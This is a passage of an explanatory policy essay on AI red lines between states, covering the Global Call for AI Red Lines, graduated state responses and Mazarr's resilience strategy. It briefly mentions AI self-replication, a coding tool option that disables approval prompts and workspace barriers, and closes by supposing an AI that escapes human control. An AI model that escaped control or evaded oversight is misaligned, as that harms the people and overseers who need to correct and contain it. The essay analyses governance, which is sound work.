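Developers release their models worldwide, so a rule in one country has limited effect. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched at the United Nations in September 2025, asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, the two leading AI powers have a dialogue on superintelligence but no way to enforce any agreement they might reach.

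Some critics argue that AI has already passed many of the lines people used to propose. In early proposals, people often considered it clearly too dangerous to let an AI act online by itself, but companies now sell AI agents for that purpose. OpenAI's coding tool has an option that turns off its requests for approval and the barriers around its workspace. Researchers have argued about what counts as self-replication while models have kept improving. The critics say that each new ability is followed by a dispute over definitions, and companies don't change what they do.

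People can often reasonably disagree about whether AI has crossed a particular line. For example, if critics say AI has already made chemical weapons too easy for novices to make, others can reply that the hard parts are obtaining ingredients and handling corrosive chemicals safely. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $30 million on a plant to make sarin, a nerve gas, and still had dangerous leaks. An AI that explained the chemistry perfectly would not remove those difficulties, though it might help with some of them.

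The critics disagree about what to do. Some think each ignored line makes the next one easier to ignore, so governments should stop drawing lines they won't enforce. Others think the mistake was basing lines on what a model can do. A line based on what a developer does, such as training a model with more than a certain amount of computing power or releasing one without certain tests, would leave less to argue about. But it would also be more arbitrary, and better methods might let a developer build something dangerous without crossing it.

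A more basic proposal is for governments to first gain the ability to stop AI development and later agree on when to use it. They would need to know where the largest training runs are and have the legal power to halt them. The June order shows that the United States can quickly withdraw a finished American model, but it didn't stop Anthropic from training the next one.

### Smaller responses between states

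A state that can only ignore a rival's AI progress or attack its data centres will probably ignore the progress until very late. Maass's preference for varied punishments suggests giving the state more options. It might first ask for an explanation, then restrict exports of chips or equipment, and turn to sabotage only if the rival continued. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a gradual escalation, but most of their stages are attacks, beginning with covert sabotage.

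In Maass's model, the least burdensome options matter most at the beginning. In the earlier example, hacking was worthwhile only against a loss of more than 10 units. A formal inquiry that carries a burden of 0.1 units and works one time in 20 is worthwhile against a loss of more than 2 units. It would usually fail, but it would tell the rival that someone had noticed the step, and the rival's answer might be informative. A state could also promise to lift a restriction once its rival reversed the step, much as the Commerce Department did after Anthropic changed its safeguards.

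Iran's record is the main reason to doubt that limited punishments work. Years of sanctions, sabotage and assassination did not stop its nuclear programme and may have sped up parts of it. Limited punishments can make a rival more determined and give it time to adapt. A country cut off from foreign chips, for example, has a strong reason to make its own. Small responses can also lead gradually to war if each side treats the other's latest move as only slightly worse than the one before.

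Graduated responses worked better with Iran when they were part of a bargain, as in the 2015 agreement. A similar bargain over AI would need something both sides could measure.

### Doing without a line

Mazarr doubts that a single clear threshold will appear on the way to superintelligence, so his strategy, Resilient Equilibrium, doesn't depend on one. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and would work together against dangers they both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also avoid using its new AI abilities in ways that looked like an attempt to dominate others.

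He doesn't expect promises alone to be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. So he wants the United States to learn as much as possible about AI progress in China and elsewhere, and to keep investing so that it never falls far behind.

The strategy centres on resilience. Part of this is protecting the AI industry from a first strike by hiding, spreading out and defending its facilities. The larger part is preparing society for attacks and accidents, with much better cybersecurity, protected infrastructure, public training, and plans for running essential services when some systems have failed. Mazarr compares this to nuclear deterrence, which kept the peace because each side could still retaliate after being attacked.

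This is close to Maass's idea of denial, and it has a great advantage over the other remedies because nobody has to decide which step went too far. A power grid that can survive a cyberattack is useful whether the attacker's AI scored 79 or 81 on some test, and whether its developer was using salami tactics or drifting.

But Mazarr's strategy does little to slow the steps. If two countries both invest to avoid falling behind, they will keep producing more capable models, and each may speed up in response to the other's investment. Hiding and spreading out data centres would also make inspections harder, which could undermine any agreement on limits.

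Defenders would have to keep pace as well. The attacks on Firefox described earlier relied on fixes that had not yet reached users, and a society can prepare for such attacks by distributing fixes faster. It is much less clear how it could prepare for an AI that escaped human control and was better at finding weaknesses than people were at repairing them. If the danger point is an AI like that, resilience might hold through every earlier step and then fail.
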